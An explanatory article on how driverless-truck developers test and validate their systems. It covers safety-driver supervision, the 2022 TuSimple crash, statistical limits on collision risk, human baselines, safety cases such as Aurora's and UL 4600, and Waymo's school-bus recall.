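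Dummies and staged traffic are simpler than real pedestrians and traffic. Waabi adds variety by inserting simulated traffic into the sensor data of a real truck as it drives on a track, a method the company explains in *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*. The truck's brakes and computer are real, so this can reveal timing and handling problems that an ordinary simulation might miss. The other vehicles are only as realistic as the simulator, so the test cannot show whether the truck's sensors would detect real ones.

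Track time is limited, so developers should use part of it to check the simulator's accuracy. Engineers can record the clearance and braking point that the simulator predicts for an encounter with an unlit car, then stage the encounter on the track at several speeds. If the results match the predictions, that is much better evidence that the simulator is accurate than a match achieved by adjusting the simulation afterwards.

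### How safety drivers supervise a truck

On public roads, a truck encounters situations that nobody thought to simulate, and engineers can see whether other drivers understand what the truck is about to do. A safety driver has to catch the software's mistakes until the developer has enough evidence to run the truck without one.

Aurora requires its safety drivers to hold a commercial driving licence. The driver can take over by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. A second person, when present, watches a laptop display of what the software detects, warns the driver about anything unusual and makes notes for the engineers.

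Waabi also uses a crew of two. Its 2023 safety document requires the crew to learn the inspections before and after each trip, defensive driving and what to do after an incident. They also learn a list of situations in which they must switch the system off, even if it seems to be driving well, because the software has not been shown to handle those situations. The truck must indicate to the driver whether the system is active, what manoeuvre is coming next and when a fault requires the driver to take over.

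The crew must also check themselves for fatigue and stop if they notice it, but tired people are poor judges of how tired they are. Aurora's cabs have cameras that record driver attentiveness, which gives supervisors a second source of information.

It is hard to stay attentive while watching a system that rarely fails. *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that drivers of partly automated cars can become complacent and let their minds wander. It also found that monitoring their contact with the steering wheel was not enough to keep them engaged. Truck crews may do better because they have training and often a colleague beside them. But as the software improves, they have less to do, and their attention may decline as failures become more surprising. Developers can measure how well crews stay alert by triggering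 steering or braking errors without warning on a closed track, late in a shift, and timing the response.

### What interventions can show

When a safety driver takes over, nobody knows for certain what the software would have done next. Aurora flags each intervention and may replay it in simulation to find out. After the takeover, the recording shows the human's driving and other people's reactions to it, so the simulator has to generate what happens next, with road users that react to the software's driving.

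The outcome of a simulation can depend on the assumed braking rate. Suppose the driver brakes for an unlit car, and the simulation shows that the software would have started responding at 140 metres. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², the truck stops 20 metres short of the car. At 3 m/s², it hits the car at about 21 mph. Engineers should therefore simulate each intervention many times, varying the braking, loads and other drivers' reactions, and report how many runs end in a collision.

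The number of interventions says much less about safety. The next table compares two invented fleets.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised miles | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Roads | Mostly open highway by day | Work zones and night driving |
| Interventions | 10 | 100 |
| Interventions that would probably have ended in a collision | 5 | 2 |

Fleet A has a tenth as many interventions as Fleet B but more than twice as many probable collisions, even though it drives on easier roads. Fleet B's total may include many takeovers that company rules required. Cautious drivers also take over more often than confident ones, and an inattentive driver may miss a dangerous error, which then never appears in the count.

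The number of interventions becomes a less reliable measure when it is used as a target, because drivers may then hesitate to take over. Kodiak tells its safety drivers to intervene whenever they want and says it does not press them to justify the decision. It generally regards interventions as good, since a long stretch without any suggests that the roads are too easy for engineers to learn much from them. This policy is sensible during development, but before removing the safety driver, the developer also needs to show that serious interventions have become very rare across the whole operational design domain (ODD).

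### The TuSimple crash

On 6 April 2022, a truck operated by TuSimple, a San Diego developer, suddenly steered left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, crossed a lane and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and an engineer were aboard, and no one was hurt.

TuSimple gave largely consistent accounts of what happened. In a report to NHTSA, quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, the company said that the driving system was not functional when the crew tried to activate it, because its computer unit had not started up properly. According to an internal company report cited in the Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old and that the system should have erased.

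The sequence was therefore roughly as follows.

1. A left-turn command remained in the system after it was out of date.
2. The crew tried to switch autonomous driving back on without completing the restart.
3. The system accepted the request and carried out the old command at about 65 mph.
4. The safety driver steered back, but the truck still hit the barrier.

The safety driver had very little time. At an illustrative sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², a truck starts to leave its lane after about 0.7 seconds and has crossed the next lane after about 2 seconds. Even an alert driver needs part of that time to notice the movement and react, and a loaded truck may tip over if the driver corrects too sharply.

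TuSimple blamed human error in a statement quoted by CDLLife, saying that two operators had not completed all the steps needed to re-engage the system safely. The operators did miss steps, but the design allowed one missed procedure to turn the steering wheel at highway speed. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the Journal that common safeguards would have prevented the crash. The system should not have engaged while it was malfunctioning, acted on commands even a few hundredths of a second old, or allowed such a sharp turn at 65 mph.

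TuSimple's response supports their view. After the crash, the company changed the system so that nobody could engage it unless the computer was fully functional. Its chief executive told analysts that the incident involved "a correctable flaw", according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*. FMCSA later closed its investigation without penalties, and NHTSA did not open one, as TuSimple (2023) announced. The lack of a penalty does not show that the design was sound.

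Safety drivers had complained earlier that turning the steering wheel did not always switch off the self-driving system, and managers dismissed their concerns, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Journal. TuSimple said it reviewed the concerns its employees raised. The accounts of the Tucson crash do not report that this happened there, but a safety driver cannot supervise a truck reliably if turning the wheel may not switch off the system.

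Before the crash, TuSimple had reported 5.4 million miles of autonomous driving without an at-fault accident, according to FreightWaves' *'That guy was nuts!'*. The fault could have appeared in those miles only if a crew had skipped the same step while an old command was waiting. Simulation can easily miss the fault too if every run begins with freshly started software.

A bench test could have found the problem without putting anyone at risk. Engineers would interrupt the start-up at each stage, leave an old command in memory and try to engage the system, which should refuse every time. Driverless trucks need the same test, because a remote specialist who approves a restart after a stop could otherwise trigger an old command with nobody in the cab to correct it.

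## Estimating the collision risk that remains

Even a driverless truck that tests well will sometimes crash, so before releasing it, the developer has to estimate how often. Developers can measure the rate of minor collisions by counting them over many miles of driving, but fatal crashes are so rare that no developer can drive far enough before release to measure their rate.

### What a clean record can prove

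Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash. If such crashes happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, which gives a 95 percent upper limit on the rate:

> r = 3 ÷ n

For a fleet that has driven 500,000 miles without a fatal crash, the upper limit on the fatal crash rate is 600 per 100 million miles. A fleet with a higher rate would have had at least a 95 percent chance of a fatal crash over that distance.

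NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026) reports that 1.58 large trucks were involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven by large trucks in 2024. An autonomous fleet that has driven 500,000 miles without a fatal crash could still have a rate nearly 400 times this human-driver average. To show a rate below 1.58, the fleet would need to drive about 190 million miles without a fatal crash. That would take 200 trucks just over five years at 500 miles a day each.

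Less severe crashes are more common, so fewer miles are enough to say something about them. The next table uses NHTSA's counts for 2024.

| Type of crash | Large trucks involved per 100 million miles | Crash-free miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.58 | 190 million |
| Injury | 37 | 8 million |
| Property damage only | 128 | 2.3 million |

Even these distances are optimistic, because a safe truck may still crash along the way. A fleet with half the average fatal crash rate has only a 22 percent chance of completing 190 million miles without one. After one fatal crash, the fleet would need about 300 million miles in total to support the same conclusion.

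Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Popov calls the required distance prohibitive and says the result led researchers to look for other methods.

Anyone applying the calculation to a real company should first check its crash record. Aurora (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of driverless miles with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions", and Aurora used the same wording in a letter about the 370,000 miles it had reached in April. This wording leaves out any collision that Aurora blames on someone else, but NHTSA's rate includes every large truck in a fatal crash, whoever caused it. The limit of 600 therefore applies to Aurora's 500,000 miles only if its driverless trucks have been in no fatal crashes, including those caused by others. Outsiders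 can compare the company's statement with the crash reports that NHTSA collects on automated vehicles.

Even a record of no collisions in 500,000 miles would prove little. At the average rate, large trucks would have about 0.8 police-reported crashes over that distance, so an ordinary fleet would have a 44 percent chance of no crashes.

The miles also come from more than one version of the truck. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* describes the July launch of the second-generation hardware. Most of the 500,000 miles predate that hardware, so they are weak evidence of how the new sensors and computer perform. Software updates weaken the older evidence further.

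### Breaking the risk into scenarios

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) avoids some of this driving by estimating the parts of the risk separately. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power and spaceflight, where they also cannot wait for accidents to happen. Smith (2024), in *Estimating Safety Risk in Autonomous Trucking using Scenario-Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, outlines how Kodiak uses it to estimate collision risk in several severity classes. For fatal collisions, the calculation is:

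> fatal collisions per mile = sum over all scenarios of (encounters per mile × chance of a collision in each encounter × chance that the collision is fatal)

Each part of the risk estimate uses different evidence. Ordinary driving shows how often a truck meets a stalled car, even if it never hits one. Simulation and track tests show how often the truck would hit a stalled car when it meets one. Crash records and the speed of impact show how likely people are to die in such a collision.

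In a hypothetical example, a truck meets an unlit car sticking out into its lane once every 10,000 miles, and 20 percent of collisions with such cars would be fatal. Engineers simulate 3,000 encounters that represent the real ones, and the truck hits nothing.

1. The rule of 3 ÷ *n* also works for encounters, so the 95 percent limit on the chance of a collision is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000.
2. Multiplying the three parts gives 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 0.2, or 2 fatal collisions per 100 million miles.
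3. With 30,000 clean runs, the limit falls to 0.2 per 100 million miles.

The first limit is useless for approving the truck, since this one scenario could alone exceed the whole average rate of 1.58. The second is much more useful. Trucks would have to drive 300 million miles to meet 30,000 such cars on the road.

The other two inputs, how often trucks meet the car and how likely a collision is to be fatal, also need evidence. If both are twice as high as assumed, the limit rises fourfold. Collisions may well be more severe than crash records suggest, because human drivers often brake before impact, while the driverless truck will hit some cars at full speed after failing to detect them.

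Adding up the upper limits for every scenario would exaggerate the total, because the true rates are very unlikely to all be at their limits at once. Suppose engineers test 50 equally frequent and equally severe scenarios, run each one 30,000 times and see no collisions. The 50 separate limits add up to 10 per 100 million miles, but the limit for all 50 together is still 0.2, because the rule applies to the sum of the 50 collision probabilities as it does to a single one. A scenario that is ten times as frequent needs ten times as many runs to keep the total at that level.

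### When simulated runs give a false limit

All these limits are valid only if the simulated encounters are a random sample of real ones. Suppose that 1 percent of stalled cars stand at an angle that makes them hard to detect, but the simulator shows them too clearly. If the real truck hits half of them, it will have 10 fatal collisions per 100 million miles with these cars alone. That is 50 times the limit from the 30,000 clean runs, and another million runs in the same simulator would not reveal the problem.

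Engineers can allow for this by adding a term for encounters that the simulator may misrepresent and assuming that the truck crashes in every one. If 1 in 10,000 encounters is of this kind, the term adds 0.2 crashes per 100 million miles, as much as the limit from the 30,000 runs. Beyond that point, checking the simulator with paired drives and track tests reduces the estimate more than extra runs do. Popov lists the effect of imperfect simulators on safety estimates among the problems researchers are still working on.

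Dependent runs can be just as misleading. Suppose engineers produced the 30,000 runs by varying 30 recorded scenes 1,000 times each. If the outcome depends almost entirely on features of the original scene, such as the colour of the car and the shape of the road, the engineers have in effect tested 30 encounters. The limit then rises from 0.2 to about 200 fatal collisions per 100 million miles.

The truth usually lies between these extremes. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many independent runs the sample is worth:

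> effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per scene − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between runs from the same scene is only 0.01, 30,000 runs provide about as much information as 2,700 independent runs, and the limit rises to about 2.2. A developer should therefore report the number of separate scenes as well as the number of runs.

Repairs can also invalidate the count. If the truck hits the car in run 1,700, engineers may correct the fault and repeat the same 3,000 runs without a collision. The software has now been adjusted to those runs, so the result no longer supports a limit of 1 collision in 1,000 encounters, and the engineers need to test 3,000 new ones. They also have to weight each collision found by an adversarial search, such as Kodiak's BreakPoint, by how likely its conditions are on the road.

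### Starting assumptions and updates

Kodiak's PRA is Bayesian. Engineers begin with a prior, a range of plausible values for an unknown quantity before the test, and update it as results arrive. The prior lets them use what they know from earlier software or similar scenarios, but it can also affect the final estimate more than the test results do.

The next table compares two developers who test encounters with the stalled car. One starts by expecting a collision in 1 of 100 encounters and the other in 1 of 10,000. Each prior counts as much as that many earlier encounters with one collision among them. The table gives the average expected rates of fatal collisions per 100 million miles. The 95 percent limits are about three times as high.

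| Simulated runs with no collision | Prior of 1 in 100 | Prior of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

After 3,000 runs, the cautious developer's estimate has fallen by 97 percent. The confident developer's estimate has hardly changed and is still less than a quarter of the cautious developer's. With enough runs, the two estimates would nearly agree. A reader who sees only the figure of 0.15 cannot tell that it mostly reflects what the confident developer assumed before running any tests.

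Smith says that a lack of evidence counts against the truck in Kodiak's assessment, which pushes engineers to test scenarios they know little about. This is a good principle, but it holds only for the cautious prior in the table and not for the confident one, which gives an untested truck an expected rate of only 0.2. An outsider would need to see Kodiak's priors to judge whether its assessment works as Smith describes.

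An update should also account for the conditions in which the miles were driven. Popov criticises the usual mileage-based calculation for treating the accident rate as the same in sunshine and heavy rain. He divides driving into five operating conditions and updates both the accident rate in each condition and the share of miles driven in it.

This can raise the estimated average accident rate even after driving without an accident. In his illustration, which deliberately uses accident rates far higher than real ones, the prior puts 10 percent of miles in the most dangerous of five conditions, and the average over all five is 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles. Five vehicles then drive 500 miles without an accident, with a quarter of those miles in the most dangerous condition. The estimate for each condition improves, but the average rises to about 2.5 because the expected share of future miles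 in the most dangerous condition is now 23 percent. A truck developer could see the same effect after adding night routes, and a single figure for all miles would not show it.

Another approach, conservative Bayesian inference, is meant to prevent developers from choosing a favourable prior. Of the priors the evidence allows, it uses the one that gives the least favourable prediction. Popov found that its predictions were slightly more optimistic than his own model's when there were no accidents. After two accidents in 500 miles, they became so pessimistic that he considers the method of little practical use. He helped develop the model he prefers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

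### Missing scenarios and double counting

The sum leaves out any scenario that nobody has listed, however dangerous it is. Engineers can estimate how likely such scenarios are from the events that surprise them. Under a rule named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events.

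Suppose supervised trucks record 1,000 safety-related events in a million miles, and 20 kinds of event appear only once. About 2 percent of future events, or 20 in every million miles, should then be of kinds not yet recorded. If 1 in 1,000 of these ended in a fatal collision, they would add 2 fatal collisions per 100 million miles, more than the average for human drivers. The 1 in 1,000 rate is a guess, but leaving these events out of the estimate would assume that they add no risk.

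Overlapping scenarios make the total risk estimate too high. An analyst might count one collision with a stalled car on a wet night three times, under stalled vehicles, rain and night driving. Engineers may then spend their time on the wrong problem. A simple remedy is to assign every encounter to exactly one scenario and check that the scenario counts add up to the number of encounters in the driving logs.

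Counting a safeguard twice is dangerous because it understates the collision risk. If the simulated truck's run-time checker was on, the measured collision rate already includes the checker's benefit. If an analyst then divides that rate by ten because the checker catches nine out of ten bad paths, the truck will look ten times safer than the tests showed.

The parts of the calculation can also depend on each other. Rain makes breakdowns harder to see and lengthens the truck's stopping distance, so multiplying average values for each may understate the risk. Engineers can represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram with a probability attached to each connection. Arshadizadeh and colleagues included their sign reader, its monitor, sensor quality and following distance in one. The network sorts the situation into six states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the learned component.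 It does not give a collision rate, so a developer would still have to work out how often each state ends in a crash.

Nobody can check for these errors from Kodiak's public account. Smith promises "Hard numbers, not gut feelings" but gives no collision rate, margin of error or list of scenarios. The account also omits the human baseline that Kodiak compares its trucks with and the names of the research centres that helped to establish it. The method is sound in principle and better suited to rare events than a count of miles, but that does not show that Kodiak's trucks are safer than human drivers. A customer could begin to find out by asking for the ten scenarios that contribute most to the total, with the evidence for each of the three factors.

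### Choosing a fair human baseline

Published rates for human drivers differ more than one might expect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, gives one in *Large trucks*. The state report *Michigan Traffic Crash Facts* gives one for heavy trucks and buses, and NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives one for all traffic.

| Source and year | What it counts | Rate per 100 million miles |
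|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 2024 | Large trucks in fatal crashes | 1.58 |
| NHTSA, 2023 | Large trucks in fatal crashes | 1.63 |
| IIHS, 2023 | Fatal crashes that involve large-truck drivers | 1.3 |
| Michigan Traffic Crash Facts, 2023 | Fatal crashes of heavy trucks and buses | 1.4 |
| NHTSA, 2024 | Deaths in all traffic | 1.19 |

The last row is the wrong baseline for a truck because it counts deaths instead of crashes and covers mostly car miles. The two national truck figures for 2023 differ by a quarter, probably because the organisations define a large truck differently. NHTSA includes everything over 10,000 lb, which covers private vehicles such as heavy pickups (FreightWaves, *Large truck crash fatalities fell 11% in 2023*). In 2024, 31 percent of the large trucks in fatal crashes weighed 26,000 lb or less. The separate figures for combination trucks (tractors with trailers) in FMCSA's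 *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* (2025) would be a better match for a long-haul truck.

The type of road matters at least as much. Interstates are the safest roads, according to IIHS, and only 25 percent of fatal crashes with large trucks happen on them. If, for illustration, 40 percent of truck miles were on interstates, the rate would be about 1.0 per 100 million miles there and about 2.0 on other roads. A driverless truck that stays on interstates and has a rate of 1.3 would have a lower rate than the national average but a higher one than human truck drivers on the same roads. Similarly, if the truck stays at the depot during ice and storms, the baseline should leave out crashes that human drivers have in those conditions.

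The baseline should also come from recent years. NHTSA's truck rate fell from 1.77 in 2022 to 1.58 in 2024, so a truck that was just better than the 2022 average would be worse than the 2024 average. The truck rate for 2025 will probably be lower again, since Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* reports that the early estimate for all traffic fell to 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

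Less severe crashes are harder to compare because they are not reported consistently. NHTSA counts fatal crashes individually but estimates injury and property-damage crashes from a sample of police reports. Human drivers do not report every scrape to the police, while a driverless truck records each contact. Comparing all of the truck's contacts with police-reported crashes therefore makes the truck look worse than it is. FMCSA's crash data includes only crashes in which someone was killed or injured or a vehicle had to be towed away, and this threshold can be applied to both human-driven and driverless trucks.

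Leaving out crashes that the developer blames on others has the opposite effect. In 22 percent of fatal crashes between a large truck and one other vehicle in 2024, the first impact was to the truck's rear. In about 6 percent, the truck was stopped in the road. If a driverless truck stops in a lane because of a false alarm and a car runs into it, the developer may blame the car's driver, even though the truck's stop contributed to the crash. A fair comparison counts every crash for both driverless trucks and human drivers, then separately reports those blamed on others, using the same rules to assign blame in both groups.

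### Rules for accepting the risk

A developer needs a limit on the estimated collision risk. Federal law does not seem to set one. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a congressional subcommittee that federal vehicle standards do not cover the safety of the driving software. The developer and the executives or board members who accept the risk on its behalf then have to set the limit themselves.

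The most lenient common rule is that the truck should be safer than the average human driver on the same roads. This rule is easy to explain and uses published figures, but it doesn't specify how sure the developer must be that the truck meets it. A truck may have a best estimate of 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is below the human average, and an upper limit of 3, which is above it. That truck passes if the rule applies to the best estimate and fails if it applies to the upper limit. The developer should state which figure it will use before it sees the results.

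Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, objects that the average is too low a standard. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, and old vehicles without modern safety equipment. In June 2026, for example, a Tesla Semi with a human driver hit two vehicles in Nevada and killed two people. *First recorded Tesla Semi crash kills two people in Nevada* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites early statements that the driver may have fallen asleep. Crashes like this raise the average, which makes it easier for a driverless truck to pass.

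A stricter rule compares the truck with an attentive, sober driver. Excluding drunk drivers lowers the truck rate only slightly, from 1.58 to about 1.52, because only 4 percent of truck drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 were over the 0.08 blood alcohol level used for ordinary drivers, compared with 25 percent of car drivers. Koopman's point about alcohol therefore matters much more for robotaxis. Fatigue and distraction are harder to measure. If, purely for illustration, they played a part in a third of the remaining crashes, the attentive driver's rate would be about 1.0.

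Both rules can still approve a truck that is dangerous to particular people. The next table shows fatal crashes per 100 million miles of total driving. The figures for human drivers are based on NHTSA's finding that 5 percent of fatal crashes involving large trucks happen in work zones. The figures for driverless trucks are invented.

| | Human drivers | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| In work zones | 0.08 | 0.40 |
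| Everywhere else | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.58 | 0.80 |

The driverless truck has half as many fatal crashes overall, fewer than even the attentive driver, but five times as many in work zones. Road workers would bear the extra risk while other people benefited. Under a rule of no unreasonable risk in any scenario, the developer could not release this truck for routes with work zones. Koopman argues for a similar legal rule, under which the driving software would owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver in every situation, so good driving elsewhere would not excuse running a red light.

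That rule is also hard to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as unreasonable, and the answer depends on how finely engineers divide the scenarios. If they define thousands of narrow scenarios, the truck is bound to be worse than a human driver in a few, and there will be too little data to tell which. It makes more sense to apply the rule to groups that people would recognise, such as road workers, pedestrians and stranded motorists.

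The main argument against strict rules is that delay also leads to deaths. If the truck in the table replaced every large truck in the country, about 2,600 fewer trucks a year would be in fatal crashes. Each year spent waiting for a perfect system would then mean many preventable deaths, and the victims of ordinary crashes matter as much as those of driverless ones.

For a first fleet of 200 trucks driving 500 miles a day, a year's delay would mean far fewer additional fatal crashes, about 0.3. If the developer learns nothing useful during the delay, a late start also postpones every larger fleet that follows. But the case for early release assumes that the truck has a rate of 0.8, which no truck developer has enough driverless miles to show. If the true rate were 4, the same 200 trucks would cause about 0.9 additional fatal crashes in a year, and a larger fleet would cause proportionally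 more.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest while there is little evidence and the fleet is small. The most defensible rule seems to be that the collision rate for the whole operation must not exceed an attentive driver's, with a separate limit for each recognisable group of people. Under this rule, the developer in the example could still run its trucks on routes without work zones while it corrects the fault, provided it can keep track of where the work zones are.

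## The safety case and the decision to release

By this stage a developer has test results, code reviews, fault tests and an estimate of the remaining collision risk. The safety case combines them into one argument. A group of people then decides whether that argument is good enough to put a driverless truck on the road.

### A branch about stopped vehicles

Engineers start a safety case with a broad claim and break it down until each piece is small enough to support with evidence. Aurora (2023) publishes the upper levels of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support it: the vehicle is safe in normal driving, it is safe when something fails, the company corrects the safety problems it finds, the vehicle copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

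The published framework contains claims but no evidence, so the following branch about the unlit car is invented. Its main claim might read:

> This truck model, running this software version on the night route between Dallas and Houston, is acceptably safe when it meets a stopped vehicle that is partly in its lane.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
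| The software detects the car from 300 metres | Night-time results by distance, on recordings the developers had not used | The recordings resemble the route | A drive in which the truck missed such a car until 150 metres |
| The planner slows down or changes lanes safely | 30,000 simulated encounters and a set of track runs | Simulated drivers react as real ones do | A track run in which the truck brakes much later than in simulation |
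| The truck stops within the planned distance | Brake tests with a full load on wet and sloping roads | Trucks in service are as well maintained as the test truck | An inspection that finds worn brakes across the fleet |
| Fatal collisions with such cars stay below 0.3 per 100 million miles | The collision risk estimate | A truck meets such a car once every 10,000 miles | Driving logs that show more frequent encounters |

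Safety engineers call a finding of this kind a defeater. If the logs show that trucks meet such a car once every 2,000 miles, the upper limit on fatal collisions rises to 1.0 per 100 million miles, from 0.2 after 30,000 runs without a collision. The claim then fails, even though the truck has not changed or hit anything. The developer could try to bring the limit back to 0.2 by running 150,000 independent encounters without a collision, make the truck drive more slowly at night, or give up the night route.

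The argument can also fail even when every sub-claim is true. The planner that keeps waiting for a gap would still be dangerous in a truck with good detection and good brakes. A reviewer therefore has to check both whether each sub-claim has evidence and whether the sub-claims together establish the main claim.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, first published it in 2020, with Koopman as its principal author. The 2023 edition added material on heavy trucks.

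The standard requires the developer to write a safety case and gives long lists of topics and known pitfalls it must address, including training data, maintenance, software tools and the behaviour of other road users. If a topic does not apply, the developer has to explain why. In the case of the unlit car, these requirements make the developer less likely to overlook that worn brakes or a dirty lens could mean that a good test result no longer holds. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular road test.

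UL 4600 also requires developers to test the argument with measurements once vehicles are in service, and to get an independent assessment. The assessor can work for the developer if the company can show that the assessor is sufficiently independent. Because developers choose their own limit on acceptable risk, two companies could both follow the standard and release trucks with very different collision rates. A statement that a safety case conforms to UL 4600 is therefore useful only alongside the developer's risk limit.

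### Safety arguments for and by language models

Some newer driving models accept instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and text and produces driving actions, often with a written explanation. Accepting instructions creates a new hazard, because a user might tell the vehicle to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAISE, a method for building safety cases for vehicles driven by vision-language-action (VLA) models. RAISE extends the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which are instructions the vehicle should carry out, together with the expected result. A vehicle that refused every instruction would avoid the dangerous ones but could not complete a trip, so the method has two argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous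 instructions and one for accepting suitable ones. Engineers break each claim down by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing.

The researchers tried the method on SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator using a camera. The example shows how the argument fits together, but it includes no new driving tests, so it is not evidence that SimLingo reliably rejects dangerous instructions. Whether an instruction is dangerous also depends on details that a short list of situations leaves out. For example, "move left" is harmless on an empty road but could be fatal if a car is beside the trailer.

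Remote staff send suggestions to a driverless truck, so its safety case needs to claim both that the truck follows good suggestions and that it rejects bad ones.

Safety cases take a lot of work to write and keep up to date, so researchers have tried using language models to draft them. Yu and colleagues cite several attempts, including one for Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, and others that ask a model to find defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might be wrong. They place their own work among the methods in which people build the case.

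That caution seems right. A language model can easily write that "night-time tests support this claim" when the tests included no unlit cars, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone that it is false. Someone has to check every piece of evidence, which is most of the work. It is safer to use a model to search for defeaters, much as it might suggest triggering conditions for a hazard analysis.

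### Aurora's release process

Aurora ties each release to a particular operational design domain (ODD) and describes roughly the following steps.

1. Engineers test each safety requirement. If the truck passes, they attach the result to the matching claim and close it.
2. If the truck fails, they record a risk.
3. The company resolves the risk, mitigates it or asks the Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, to accept it.
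4. The leaders in charge of areas such as software, hardware and operations review the safety case, the test results, the main metrics and the operating procedures.
5. The board decides whether to launch. It can ask for more work before it signs.

Suppose the truck detects the unlit car at 240 metres on wet nights instead of the required 300. Engineers could resolve the risk by retraining the perception software until it passes. They could mitigate it by limiting the truck to 55 mph on wet nights. At that speed, the truck would stop in about 210 metres with half the federal minimum braking. Or the board could accept the risk and release the truck unchanged, and the truck may then hit some unlit cars.

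Accepted risks add up. If a company accepts forty risks that each add 0.02 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the total is 0.8, half the rate for trucks with human drivers. Aurora's board rightly looks at the outstanding risks together in a Global Risk Review. However, the company rates risks on a common matrix of likelihood and severity, and ratings such as "low" can't be added together. The board would need the total as a collision rate to compare it with any of the acceptance rules for residual risk.

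### Independence and commercial pressure

The members of Aurora's board run the departments whose work they judge. Each is responsible for the risks from their own area, and the chief executive is ultimately accountable for safety. An advantage is that these people understand the system and have the authority to fix it, but they are also responsible for schedules and budgets. Aurora says it considers business and legal risks in its release process, and that the process must meet "velocity and cost expectations" as well as provide high confidence in safety.

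The pressure on the board to approve a launch is visible from outside. Aurora announced in its 2025 safety report that it was nearing its commercial launch while the driverless safety case was still open, so a refusal by the board would have been embarrassing. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by FreightWaves said that investors and customers kept asking for an empty cab before the July 2026 launch of trucks without observers, and called the empty cab "the final significant milestone". This doesn't show that the board approved something it should have refused, but outsiders have little means of checking.

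Aurora employees can report a safety concern without facing discipline, and can ask the company to ground the fleet. An external Safety Advisory Board meets with the company every month. Its members include a former head of NHTSA and a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Aurora says the board provides an outside perspective, and does not mention a vote on releases.

A stronger arrangement would give a veto to someone whose pay and targets do not depend on the launch date. The board could also set its limits before it sees the results, record any dissent and publish how many releases it has delayed. Banning insiders outright would probably make decisions worse, since outsiders could miss problems that an engineer on the project would recognise at once.

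### What a change reopens

Aurora keeps separate safety cases for different uses. The case for supervised driving includes claims about how the company hires and trains vehicle operators. Those claims no longer apply once the cab is empty, so the driverless case replaces them. Smaller changes require reviewing parts of a case again.

| Change | What engineers need to check again | What may still hold |
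|---|---|---|
| New route | Road layouts, work zones, weather, stopping places, mobile coverage and how often each hazard occurs | Brake tests and most fault tests |
| New truck model | Braking, steering, sensor positions, backup systems and the simulator's model of the truck | Traffic rules and much of the scenario data |
| Retrained model | Results for every scenario type, the interaction with the planner and the run-time checker, and the risk estimate | Mechanical tests |
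| Removal of the safety driver | Fault handling, remote support and every argument that relied on a takeover | Results from tests in which nobody intervened |

The last column is the most dangerous because engineers can only guess which evidence still holds after a change. They also need exact records of which software runs on which hardware. Aurora keeps such records and says they ensure that trucks receive only tested and approved changes.

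### Waymo's school-bus violations

An example from robotaxis shows how that guess can go wrong. American drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. The release of 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The feature itself had not changed, but with the new predictions it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to make way.

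A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed this. The equivalent test for a truck would keep the simulation running after the truck stops behind a stalled car, to check that a new prediction model does not make the truck start moving again.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. The company validated a fix and installed it in steps between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. In December it decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and reported no collisions.

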